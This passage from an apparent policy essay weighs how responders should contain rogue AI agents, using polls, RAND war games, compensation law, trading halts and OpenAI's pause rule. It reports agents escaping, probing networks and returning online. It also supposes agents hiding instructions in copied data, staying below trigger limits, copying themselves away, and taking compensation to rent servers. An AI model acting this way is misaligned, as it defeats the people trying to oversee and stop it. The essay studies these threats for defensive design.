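The formula for the social threshold gives a rough check on whether the closures were worthwhile. Suppose a nuclear disaster in Germany would cost €500 billion and the closures would certainly prevent it. The closures would then be justified if the chance of a disaster without them was above a threshold of between 0.6% and 1.6% a year, or one disaster every 60 to 170 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.13% chance of a disaster each year.

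The estimate is uncertain. A 2019 version of the same paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and the total depends heavily on the dollar value a researcher assigns to each early death. Supporters of the phase-out can argue that it encouraged investment in renewable energy and avoided nuclear waste. Fear wasn't the only cause, either. Germany had agreed in 2000 to abandon nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima, so the closures partly restored an older plan. Even so, the gap between 0.13% and 0.6% leaves considerable room for error, and the closures were probably an over-response.

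In both cases, the over-response harmed people who were as hard to identify as the beneficiaries of prevention usually are. Nobody can say which drivers would have survived if more people had flown, or which Germans died because a particular coal plant ran longer. The vivid harm was the one people were trying to avoid. When responders contain a rogue AI early, the vivid harm is a shopkeeper's frozen account. After a rogue AI has killed somebody, the death is likely to be far more vivid than the frozen account, and the pressure on responders could shift toward doing too much.

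### What Americans said in 2026

Polls show little change in opinion about AI, which should have shifted sharply if the summer's incidents had set off an availability cascade. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63%. A May poll by YouGov (2026) found that 71% said AI was moving too fast. In late September, after the Hugging Face attack, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults put the figure at 64%, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

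These polls aren't strictly comparable. Pew's figure would be 75% without the 16% of people it recorded as unsure. But differences between the polls are unlikely to have hidden a large rise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also found that views on regulating AI had barely changed since March. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of people who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, though that was between late 2024 and August 2026. People may have felt more strongly without changing their answers.

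The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults in late September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while only 33% worried more about the agents. An appeal to stop criminals who use AI might therefore win more support than an appeal to stop a rogue AI.

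The most important question for containment is whether people would accept a cost to themselves. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives some of the AP-NORC poll's wording, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll that attached a cost to people's answers.

| What the poll asked | Answer | Who would mainly bear the cost |
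|---|---|---|
| How important is it for the US government to ensure AI stays under human control? (Fortune) | About 80% extremely or very important | Not mentioned |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% yes | AI companies |
| What should US companies do about the pace of development? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | AI companies |
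| Would you support a new data centre in your area? (RealClearPolling) | 37% yes, falling to 23% if it added $5 a month to your energy bill | The person answering |

The last answer concerns the cost of having more AI, so it doesn't directly measure support for shutdowns. But if $5 a month can turn so many people against a data centre, losing a bank's website for a fortnight might turn many against containment. None of these polls asked about such an outage. The early popularity of lockdowns in 2020 is only a rough guide, because lockdowns also protected the people they restricted.

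CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same general preference for slowing AI development over stopping it. Companies and officials who cite such polls as a mandate for a drastic shutdown would be reading too much into them.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

War games give better evidence of how officials might behave in an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players acted as members of a National Security Council committee advising the president. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

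In the first half, a cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

All four groups wanted to disconnect critical infrastructure and shut down machines that might be infected. Players said they were pushed towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones, because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. Their ideas for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, later examined such weapons and doubted that they would work.

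This is the clearest sign that responders might over-respond, but acting strongly under uncertainty can be correct. The research on invasive species found that fast and unpredictable spread calls for immediate action, and the agents in the scenario spread very fast. The players' main difficulty was that they didn't know how much their own measures would damage the economy and society, and they asked for estimates that nobody had. Suppose a shutdown would avert $1 trillion of harm if the danger were real, and would cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The social threshold would then be between 1% and 100%, so the players couldn't have told whether they were doing too little or too much.

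The players also showed some restraint. Every group questioned whether the government could carry out a wide-scale shutdown, and players wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. In the two exercises where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

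Blaming the wrong attacker might be the most dangerous form of over-response. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war requiring a forceful response, including around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first few days could start a war and lose the partner it most needed for containment.

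The exercises can't show that officials would act early, because 26 people had already died when they began. The harm was visible and had identifiable victims, and the theory of under-response also predicts strong action under those conditions. The players had no angry customers or voters to face afterwards, so b was close to zero. The scenario also included shutting down digital systems as an option. A more revealing exercise would begin with no deaths, a 10% suspicion and a list of the hospitals and businesses that a shutdown would disconnect.

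### The PHP scare of October 2026

The scare over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested how responders act before much visible harm has occurred. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word had leaked early and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Rumours of an internet lockdown spread. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

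Little visible harm followed in the first days. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins show that the flaws were real and that attackers were looking for them. As with the year-2000 problem, we can't tell from the quiet outcome how much damage the precautions prevented. Site owners who installed the fixes may have prevented far more damage than those who limited access.

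The decision to limit access is easier to judge by its likely cost. Suppose restricting a website for two days costs $100,000, and a break-in would cost $10 million. If the restriction works, it is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during those two days is above 1%. Attackers were searching for two serious flaws in such common software, so a famous website could reasonably have estimated its own risk at more than 1%. The restrictions were therefore probably sensible, even if no attack would have come.

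A general lockdown of the internet would have been much harder to defend. It would have cut off people whose websites didn't use PHP, and it could have stopped the owners of vulnerable sites from downloading the fixes. The public talked about a lockdown, but the organisations involved chose much narrower measures. This is evidence against the idea that rumours quickly push responders into extreme action.

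The case is weak evidence for either theory about rogue AI. The feared attackers were people using AI, so there was no rogue AI to contain. The BBC and Wikimedia were also protecting their own systems, unlike a cloud provider that suspends its customers to protect strangers.

### Broad restrictions and uncontained agents

A country could over-respond to AI in general while under-responding to particular rogue agents. Voters would restrict AI through whatever measure they had, while responders left rogue agents running on servers that people needed. Both could happen because different people make the two decisions, and the decisions have different downsides.

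The 2026 votes against data centres appear at first to be an example of over-response. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) reported that New Orleans had already paused data centres in July. Opposition was also growing much faster than support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition had risen by 12 points to 61%. Quinnipiac's figures, reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), rose from 65% in March to 72% in September.

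Americans have been restricting data centers but have done little to create powers that would help contain the AI agents running in them. The state laws were weakened, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

A ban on new data centres would hardly affect a rogue AI, because it could keep running on existing servers. The ban might even make containment more expensive. If computing power became scarce, customers of a suspended server would struggle to find another, and their losses would grow.

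But fear of rogue AI probably explains only a small part of these votes. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These are ordinary local concerns, and a town that rejects a data centre because of them isn't necessarily over-responding. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who didn't support a local data centre what payment would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that many saw it as a nuisance they could be compensated for, though 22% would want more than $1 million.

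Other polls suggest that worries about AI itself play some part. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a survey in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre. In June the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that voters preferred a data centre with AI safety rules to one without by 74% to 6%. That margin means little, because the institute campaigns for such rules and almost anyone would choose "guardrails" over "no rules". A more informative result is that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said they would accept a local data centre with safety rules.

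Some politicians combine the two concerns. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that even a 5% chance of disasters such as a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy was too great, according to Common Dreams (2026). He called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. Objecting to a 5% risk isn't probability neglect, since the social threshold in the cloud provider example is only 4%. But a construction pause is harder to justify. If it averted just 1% of the $1 billion of harm in that example, then at a 5% probability it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $500,000. Pausing model development makes more sense because it could delay more dangerous agents, though it would not remove any that had already escaped.

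There is no good evidence yet that broad restrictions are replacing containment. Town councils decide where companies can build, but not which accounts a cloud provider suspends. Public anger may even help, because it makes warnings harder to ignore. In late September, 71% of people preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Politicians who won office by opposing data centres could now use that support to secure emergency powers and money for investigators, or decide that the building bans were enough.

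## Can compensating bystanders make containment acceptable?

Whether a responder does too little or too much depends partly on how loudly bystanders object, and compensating them might make them object less. A customer who loses $100 when a provider suspends her account has less to complain about if she gets $75 back within days. At present she would probably get nothing. American law often denies compensation even to people whose homes the police have wrecked, and it offers even less to the customers of a private company. A compensation fund could bring a hesitant responder much closer to the right decision, but its effect depends heavily on how it is designed, especially who pays for it.

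### Emergencies and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts have long made an exception for public necessity, which lets officials destroy property to stop an imminent disaster, such as a spreading fire, without paying the owner.

The traditional argument for the exception is that liability causes delay. A Pennsylvania court in 1788 retold a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor refused to pull down forty wooden houses because he feared liability, and half the city burned. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated this fear of hesitation as the exception's guiding rationale. The model of blame and credit predicts the same hesitation. But the mayor was apparently worried about being personally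 liable for the damage. If London had promised to pay the owners from public money, he would have had less reason to wait. The story therefore supports protecting the responder from liability, but it gives little reason to leave the owners unpaid.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court let Virginia cut down red cedars that carried a fungus. The fungus did the cedars little harm but ruined apples up to two miles away, and apples were worth far more to the state. The Miller family could keep the wood and got $100 for the cost of removing their trees, but nothing for the fall in their property's value, which they put at $5,000 to $7,000. The Court rejected omission bias, reasoning that Virginia had to sacrifice one kind of property or the other and that letting the orchards suffer would have been "none the less a choice".

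In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil terminals in Manila that the US Army blew up in December 1941 as Japanese troops entered the city. The government had paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army used or destroyed. Two dissenting justices agreed that the Army had been right to destroy the terminals but thought the public should bear the loss.

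Vicki Baker's case shows how long a bystander may have to fight for compensation. In July 2020 an armed fugitive took a 15-year-old girl hostage in Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. Police used explosives, armoured vehicles and toxic gas, and a jury later put the damage at $59,656.59. Her insurer wouldn't cover what the police had done. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Takings Clause didn't entitle her to compensation, because the damage had been necessary to prevent imminent harm to people, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. She then asked for judgment under the Texas Constitution. The Fifth Circuit upheld the full award in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026), almost six years after the raid. It relied on a 1980 Texas decision that innocent third parties are entitled to payment even if the police did nothing wrong.

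Baker lost her federal claim partly because she had agreed that the police acted properly. A rule like that gives bystanders a reason to argue that containment was unnecessary, and this claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove after a rogue AI had been successfully contained. The Texas rule is better for both responders and bystanders, because a bystander can accept that the responder was right and still be compensated.

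The federal courts disagree about how wide the exception is. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), a print shop owner received no compensation after police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into the shop during a 13-hour standoff. According to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026), the Ninth Circuit exempts necessary police actions from the duty to compensate, while the Seventh Circuit exempts any use of the police power. Amy Hadley of Indiana therefore lost her claim in the Seventh Circuit for at least $16,000 of damage, although police had raided her home by mistake. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear either case. Two justices wrote that the source and limits of any such exemption remain an open question. State constitutions may offer owners more protection. *SWAT takings* reports that Georgia's Supreme Court held in September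 2026 that the state isn't automatically immune when it damages property under its police power.

Customers hurt by the containment of a rogue AI would have a weaker claim than any of these owners. A court would first have to decide whether the government had "taken" anything by freezing an account for two weeks. If the provider froze the account on its own initiative, the Takings Clause wouldn't apply.

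### Germany pays the person singled out

Under German police law, by contrast, the state generally owes compensation when the police lawfully act against someone who isn't responsible for a danger, or injure an uninvolved person while dealing with it. The state can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the danger. The compensation covers ordinary lost earnings, but under the federal police statute it covers larger lost profits only where refusing them would be unduly harsh.

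The rule also deals with complicity. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that a landlord can generally claim for damage from a lawful police search of a tenant's flat, but not if he knew, or plainly should have realised, that the tenant was using it for crime. A similar test could allow compensation for a customer whose server was hijacked by rogue agents but deny it to one who rented them the server and asked no questions.

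German law also limits compensation. In 2022 the same court rejected a claim by the owner of a hotel and restaurant that had closed during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The court left it to the legislature to help businesses hit by such general measures, and the legislature had set up aid programmes. A German business might therefore be paid if officials seized its server, but not if they shut down a whole cloud region. Like the Takings Clause, these rules apply to the state, not to a private provider acting alone.

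### Payments for destroyed poultry

Governments have paid farmers for diseased livestock for generations, partly because a farmer who expects no payment may hide an outbreak. US payments are based on an animal's market value when officials destroy it, so a farmer who waits until most of the flock has died can expect less. APHIS, the US agency for animal and plant health, publishes standard values each year and says that predictable payments support early reporting. That is plausible, but it is the agency's account of its own policy rather than a measured effect.

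The drawback is that farmers may take fewer precautions. The Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) shows the government tightening its conditions three times:

| Date | What a large poultry farm had to do to be paid for destroyed birds |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 outbreak | Nothing beyond losing the birds |
| February 2016 | State that it had a biosecurity plan and was following it |
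| August 2018 | Have an auditor check the plan and records every two years |
| December 2024 | Pass an inspection of the premises before restocking after an infection, or before bringing birds into the buffer zone around an outbreak |

The paperwork wasn't enough to prevent reinfection. In the bird flu outbreak that began in 2022, 67 commercial premises caught the virus at least twice, and 19 at least three times. By November 2024 those 67 had received about $227 million, or 18% of the $1.25 billion paid to farms. Wild birds spread the virus, so some would have been reinfected however careful they were. But none of the previously infected farms that volunteered for an inspection caught it again within 180 days. Farms that volunteer are probably more careful anyway, so this result overstates what inspection achieves.

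A compensation fund for suspended accounts could create the same problem. Suppose a security measure costs a customer $5 a year and cuts the yearly chance of suspension from 10% to 2%. If a suspension would cost the customer $100, the measure saves $8 a year on average and is worth buying. If a fund repays 75% of the loss, the measure saves the customer only $2, and they probably won't buy it. The fund could pay only customers who take basic precautions, such as two-step login, that the provider can check automatically. It shouldn't rely on customers' own statements, as the 2016 poultry rule more or less did.

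The government exempts small farms from these conditions, but more than 97% of turkeys and 99% of chickens raised for meat live on larger farms, so the exemption leaves out few of these birds. A fund for AI incidents couldn't safely exempt small accounts, since agents may spread through thousands of them.

### Speed and proof

Vaccine injury schemes show how much compensation depends on the standard of proof. The main American programme, which began in 1988, presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in its table and appeared within the table's time limit. Even so, contested claims often take years to resolve. The programme funds awards through a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

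A separate programme for emergency measures covers COVID-19 vaccines. It has no comparable table for these vaccines, so claimants must prove causation with strong medical evidence. They must also apply within a year of vaccination. By mid-2025 the programme had received more than 13,000 claims related to COVID-19 and had paid only a few dozen. Many of the rejections may have been justified, but a scheme with that record would do little to reassure a shopkeeper who needed money this month.

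Proving causation should be much easier for a suspended account, because the provider's logs record when the suspension began and ended. The size of the loss is harder to prove. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses before checking their losses, and asked them only to return what they didn't spend. These advances totaled about $1.2 million, and the insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. This is a close parallel to containment, since the evacuation was also a precaution. Paying before checking works best for small sums, and when the payer knows that the claimants are real people.

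### Keeping people online instead of paying them

Responders can sometimes avoid the loss altogether. The DNSChanger malware made infected computers look up website addresses on servers run by criminals, who profited by redirecting people to other sites and advertisements. It had infected about four million computers by November 2011, when the FBI and Estonian police broke up the gang. Switching off the servers would have cut those computers off from most of the web.

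The FBI instead got a court order under which a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, ran clean servers in their place. The order was due to end in March 2012, but a judge extended it to 9 July because so many computers were still infected. According to press reports, this cost the government about $87,000, or roughly two cents per infected computer. Paying each owner even $10 for a lost connection would have cost $40 million.

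The temporary servers kept infected computers online, so the people using them had little reason to notice the infection. Google and Facebook showed warnings to affected users, and internet providers contacted customers, yet more than 200,000 computers apparently still relied on the servers when they closed. Several internet providers had set up their own substitute servers, and the final shutdown caused little disruption.

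A cloud provider could similarly give suspended customers a clean server and a copy of their data. If this cost $20 per customer and prevented 80% of the losses, the containment cost in the example of 200,000 accounts would fall from $20 million to $8 million, including $4 million for the replacement servers. The social threshold would drop from 4% to 1.6%. Replacement is therefore better than compensation where it works. It would fail if the copied data contained instructions hidden by the agents, or if spare computing power ran out. DNSChanger was an unusually easy case, because one simple service could replace another and the program did nothing to regain control.

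### What a fund does to the responder's threshold

Compensation transfers a loss but doesn't remove it. If a fund pays bystanders $15 million of their $20 million loss, whoever finances the fund loses that $15 million, and society's total loss is still $20 million. The social threshold stays at 4%, or rises to 4.3% if running the fund costs another $1.5 million. As a secondary benefit, prompt payment may reduce the total loss somewhat by saving a few firms from bankruptcy.

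The responder's threshold can change much more. Suppose, as before, that the responder gets credit for a tenth of the harm it averts (k = 0.1), and that it is blamed for the bystanders' uncompensated losses.

| Arrangement | Cost the responder feels | Responder's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $20 million | 40% |
| Outside fund pays 75% | $5 million | 10% |
| Responder pays 75% itself | $20 million | 40% |
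| Outside fund pays 75% and charges the responder a fifth of that | $8 million | 16% |
| Outside fund pays 90% | $2 million | 4% |
| Outside fund pays everything | Nothing | 0% |

If the responder pays the compensation itself, a $15 million bill replaces the blame for $15 million in losses, and the responder is as reluctant to act as before. Requiring AI companies to compensate every customer they suspend therefore wouldn't make them act sooner, though it may seem fair. A fixed annual contribution to a shared fund wouldn't discourage them from acting, because they would owe the same amount either way.

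The fund would also give a hesitant responder more time. If containment costs double every two weeks, the responder's threshold passes 100% after about two and a half weeks without compensation, but only after more than six and a half weeks if the fund pays 75%. The fund would owe $150 million by then, so its managers would have a strong reason to press for earlier action.

The last row of the table shows that a responder that feels none of the cost would suspend 200,000 accounts on the slightest suspicion. The right share to repay in this example is 90%, but that depends on k, which changes. If a frightening incident raised k to 0.5, the responder's threshold would be 8% without a fund and only 2% with one that repaid 75%, so the fund would cause over-response.

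This assumes that blame decreases in proportion to the money repaid, which is doubtful. The city of McKinney offered Baker the full amount of her damages before the trial. She refused because she wanted the city to change its policy for others in her position.

### Who should pay?

*The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel, 2004) explains that Virginia's original 1914 law entitled owners to damages for cedars that were cut, financed by a special tax on apple trees. This was sensible because the people who gained from the cutting paid for it. The beneficiaries of containing a rogue AI are harder to tax because nobody knows who they are, so the obvious sources of compensation are general taxation and a levy on AI companies.

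A levy should depend on how often a company's agents escape, not on how often it suspends accounts. That would reward prevention without penalising containment. But a company charged for every reported escape has a reason to report fewer, so the levy would need penalties for concealment and perhaps a discount for prompt disclosure. When investigators can't identify the developer, or the agents come from a freely downloadable model, general taxation may be the only practical source of compensation.

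Cloud providers that contain someone else's agents have the strongest case for outside funding. If they had to pay for suspensions that mainly protect strangers, looking for the agents would leave them worse off.

### How much, and to whom?

Paying everyone a standard sum is quick and cheap, but it can undercompensate the people whose losses matter most. Suppose that of the 200,000 customers, 199,000 lose $50 each and 1,000 lose $10,050 each, for a total of $20 million. Paying everyone $75 would cost $15 million. Most customers would gain $25, while the 1,000 who lost most would still be short almost $10 million in total. The responder's threshold would fall only to about 20%, and probably not even that far, because those 1,000 customers are the most likely to sue or talk to journalists.

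A mixed scheme does better with the same $15 million. The fund could automatically pay everyone $50 and then repay half of any larger loss that a customer can prove. This leaves only $5 million unpaid and lowers the threshold to 10%. If each detailed claim cost $500 to check, checking all 1,000 would cost $500,000, compared with $8 million for checking every account at just $40 each.

Fraud could be unusually dangerous here because the rogue AI might claim compensation. If agents had opened 5% of the suspended accounts under false names, automatic payments of $50 would give them $500,000 to rent more servers. Credit on future bills wouldn't solve this, since computing power may be what the agents want. The fund should automatically pay only accounts with an established history or a verified owner, and let everyone else apply through the ordinary appeals process.

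More ordinary opportunism nearly ruined Virginia's scheme. Most cedars were worth more as timber than standing, and many farmers were happy to have them cleared. But some waited for the apple growers to cut the trees and then claimed damages in court. The growers began to resist these claims, and the courts eventually stopped awarding anything for lost property value. Fischel thinks this was the right result, because calculating the small sums owed would have cost far more than the sums themselves. An AI fund could limit the problem by paying nothing for accounts that had been inactive for months.

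The fund should exclude people who knowingly hosted the agents, but excluding them completely could discourage reporting. Someone who realises halfway through an incident that she has been renting her computer to a rogue AI might keep quiet if reporting it would leave her with no compensation. Partial payment for early reporting, as in livestock compensation schemes, would give her a reason to come forward. The payment would have to be less than the agents were paying her, or people might host them in order to report them.

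### Insurance and proposals for AI funds

Private insurance fills little of this gap. Cyber policies commonly cover income lost when an attack or technical failure stops a business's own systems, and some cover failures at its cloud provider. These policies typically have a waiting period of around 8 to 12 hours and exclude failures of the wider internet. Some also cover a voluntary shutdown, in which a business switches off its own systems to limit an attack.

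An ordered shutdown doesn't fit these categories well. Many policies exclude seizure or other action by a public authority, and a suspension for suspected misuse may count as neither an attack nor a technical failure. Similarly, Reason notes that property insurance policies often exclude damage that the government causes. Coverage depends on the wording of each policy, but a small business shouldn't assume that it is covered.

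Even when an insurance policy applies, it may pay only a small part of the loss. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of that loss.

Proposals for AI-specific funds mostly concern harm caused by AI, and no prominent one appears to focus on people who lose accounts or servers during containment. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for certain robots, with a fund for victims whom no policy covered. Several researchers have since proposed adapting the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, under which all reactor operators contribute if one has an accident too costly for its own insurance. The Act also covers liability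 from precautionary evacuations, even if no radiation escapes, and an AI version could likewise cover liability from precautionary shutdowns.

### Losses that money can't repair

Money cannot make up for some losses. The explosions in Baker's house blinded and deafened her dog and destroyed a doll collection that came from her mother. If a hospital loses its records system, a patient may die, and no payment would help that patient. Responders should exempt such services from the shutdown or give them a replacement before it begins, rather than rely on compensating people afterwards.

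A large enough shutdown would also exhaust the fund. If closing a cloud region cost its customers $10 billion, a $500 million fund could repay only 5% of their losses, and the responder's threshold for acting would hardly change. A government could promise to cover the rest, but businesses might not believe the promise until they saw the money. Compensation is therefore most useful for account suspensions and other small measures, which a responder would also use early.

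Cheap compensation might also make responders careless. A provider that knew its customers would be compensated might suspend 200,000 accounts when a better search would have found the 5,000 that mattered. Charging the provider a fifth of the payments, as in the table, would discourage this but also raise its threshold for suspending accounts. A more precise remedy is to charge it only for suspensions that an independent reviewer finds careless given the evidence available at the time. The reviewer would have to avoid judging by the outcome, since acting on a suspicion can be right even if the suspicion proves false.

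People may also care about more than money. In Augusta County, Virginia, apple growers visited every cedar owner to explain the disease before cutting, and fewer than 2% appealed. Growers in Shenandoah County skipped the visits and met more opposition, and Fischel suspects a connection with the Millers' lawsuit, which began there. In Shepherdstown, West Virginia, residents fought the cutting in court and in the cedar groves. Infected cedars stood just across the Potomac in Maryland, where nobody could cut them, so felling the town's trees did little to protect the orchards. Customers could react the same way if a provider suspended them while the same agents kept running at its competitors.

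## Can rules set in advance correct the bias?

A compensation fund reduces the burden of containment on bystanders, while a rule set in advance directly addresses the responder's reluctance to act. The rule fixes the conditions for containment before anyone knows who the bystanders will be, which could remove much of the pressure to spare particular people. It does less to counter a company's reluctance to lose its own profits, and if the trigger is badly chosen, responders will repeat the same mistake in every incident.

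### Deciding before anyone has a name

Suppose the cloud provider asks its 10 million customers to accept a contract term committing it to suspend suspect accounts whenever the probability of serious harm reaches 20%. Nobody knows which 200,000 accounts the next incident will involve, so each customer faces a 2% chance of losing $100, or $2 on average. Containment at that probability averts an expected $100 million of harm. If only a quarter of that harm would have fallen on the provider's customers, each avoids an average of $2.50 in harm, which is more than the $2 loss. Most should therefore accept the term, including the 200,000 who will later be furious that their accounts were suspended. Some businesses already want something similar. TechTarget reports that companies are asking AI vendors to write kill-switch-like capabilities into their contracts.

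A rule also lets a manager who suspends an AI shopkeeper point to the trigger instead of defending a personal judgement, while anyone who ignores the trigger has to explain why. Omission bias might then favour containment, because departing from the rule, rather than suspending the AI, would feel like the action.

The evidence that early decisions are less biased is thin. The ventilator experiments suggest that advance rules help mainly by keeping the losers anonymous.

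Setting rules in advance doesn't remove the profit motive, because a company that would lose $60 million by withdrawing a model knows this when it writes the rule. Meta's reported policy of banning suspected scam advertisers only at 95% certainty was also a rule set in advance. A company's rules will therefore probably need outside approval.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of rule for accidents and for adversaries.

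| | Circuit breaker | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stopping accidents, such as automated systems triggering one another | Stopping an AI that resists control |
| What starts it | A measurement crosses a limit | An official authorises the next step |
| What ends it | A quick reset after checks | Verification that the threat has gone |
| Political cost of preparing it | Low | High |

Nuclear reactors and power grids already have circuit breakers of this kind. Escalation draws on Cold War nuclear strategy, with increasingly senior officials authorising increasingly damaging steps. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers designed so that their own failure disconnects the system, and suggests restarting it in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

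He would rarely use automatic triggers for the most destructive measures, because false alarms would cost too much. If a trigger mistakenly shut down a country's power once a century, and each shutdown cost $1 trillion, the average cost would be $10 billion a year.

His scheme leaves open how responders would tell an accident from an adversary in time. The Hugging Face incident looked like an accident at first, because the agents had been given impossible tasks and a shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing, much as a circuit breaker resets. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. A safer rule would stop agents automatically but allow only people to restart them, once investigators understand the cause.

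### Lessons from stock exchanges

American stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. The early triggers were falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index. In 1988 the first trigger, 250 points, was a fall of about 12%. By 27 October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that this was only about 4.5%. The index hit that trigger that day, and trading stopped for half an hour. The index hit the second trigger 24 minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the US market regulator later reported that some traders had hurried to sell before the second halt. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998.

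China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The triggers were so close together that after the first, traders rushed to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The economist Hui Chen and colleagues have since shown in a theoretical model that the prospect of a halt can make large falls more likely.

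Halts can also trigger far too often. On 24 August 2015, rules for pausing individual securities halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. These halts probably made it harder for traders to keep each fund's price in line with the value of its holdings.

The market-wide halts of March 2020 went better. Falls of 7% stopped American stock trading for 15 minutes on four days, and the market did not reach the next trigger, at 13%, on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found little sign of a rush to sell beforehand, though the exchanges were judging their own rule.

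An AI trigger could easily repeat the mistakes of 1997 and 2016. If a provider set its limit at a fixed number of suspicious logins, ordinary growth in agent traffic would eventually trip it every day. An AI that knew the limit might stay just below it, or copy itself elsewhere before crossing it. Providers should therefore review their triggers often and show the exact limits only to auditors. Trading halts are an easier case than AI containment, because exchanges can measure a fall in prices exactly and a 15-minute pause costs most investors little.

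### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing AI agents in August 2026. When its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, according to Fortune (2026), so agents might have about an hour before anyone stops them.

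The rule shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue. Suppose responders require 95% certainty before they call an alert real or false. If they need proof of danger, they pause only when the probability of danger is above 95%. Under OpenAI's rule, they continue only when it is below 5%. Most new kinds of incident will fall between those two thresholds after half an hour, so the burden of proof will usually determine whether responders pause.

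On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to agents probing the network and let the test continue. Under the new rule they should have paused the test, because the alarm was genuine. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts. If the system had rated the probing as minor because it happened during a hacking test, the rule's 30-minute period would not have started.

Pausing too often would cost little in a case like that. In the earlier example, stopping the test for two weeks cost $1 million, so a 12-hour pause would cost about $36,000. If the pause would prevent an incident that costs $4 million to investigate, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that incident is above 0.9%. However, Fortune describes the rule as covering training runs and evaluations, where pausing rarely hurts bystanders. OpenAI has therefore introduced it where the bias against containment is probably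 weakest.

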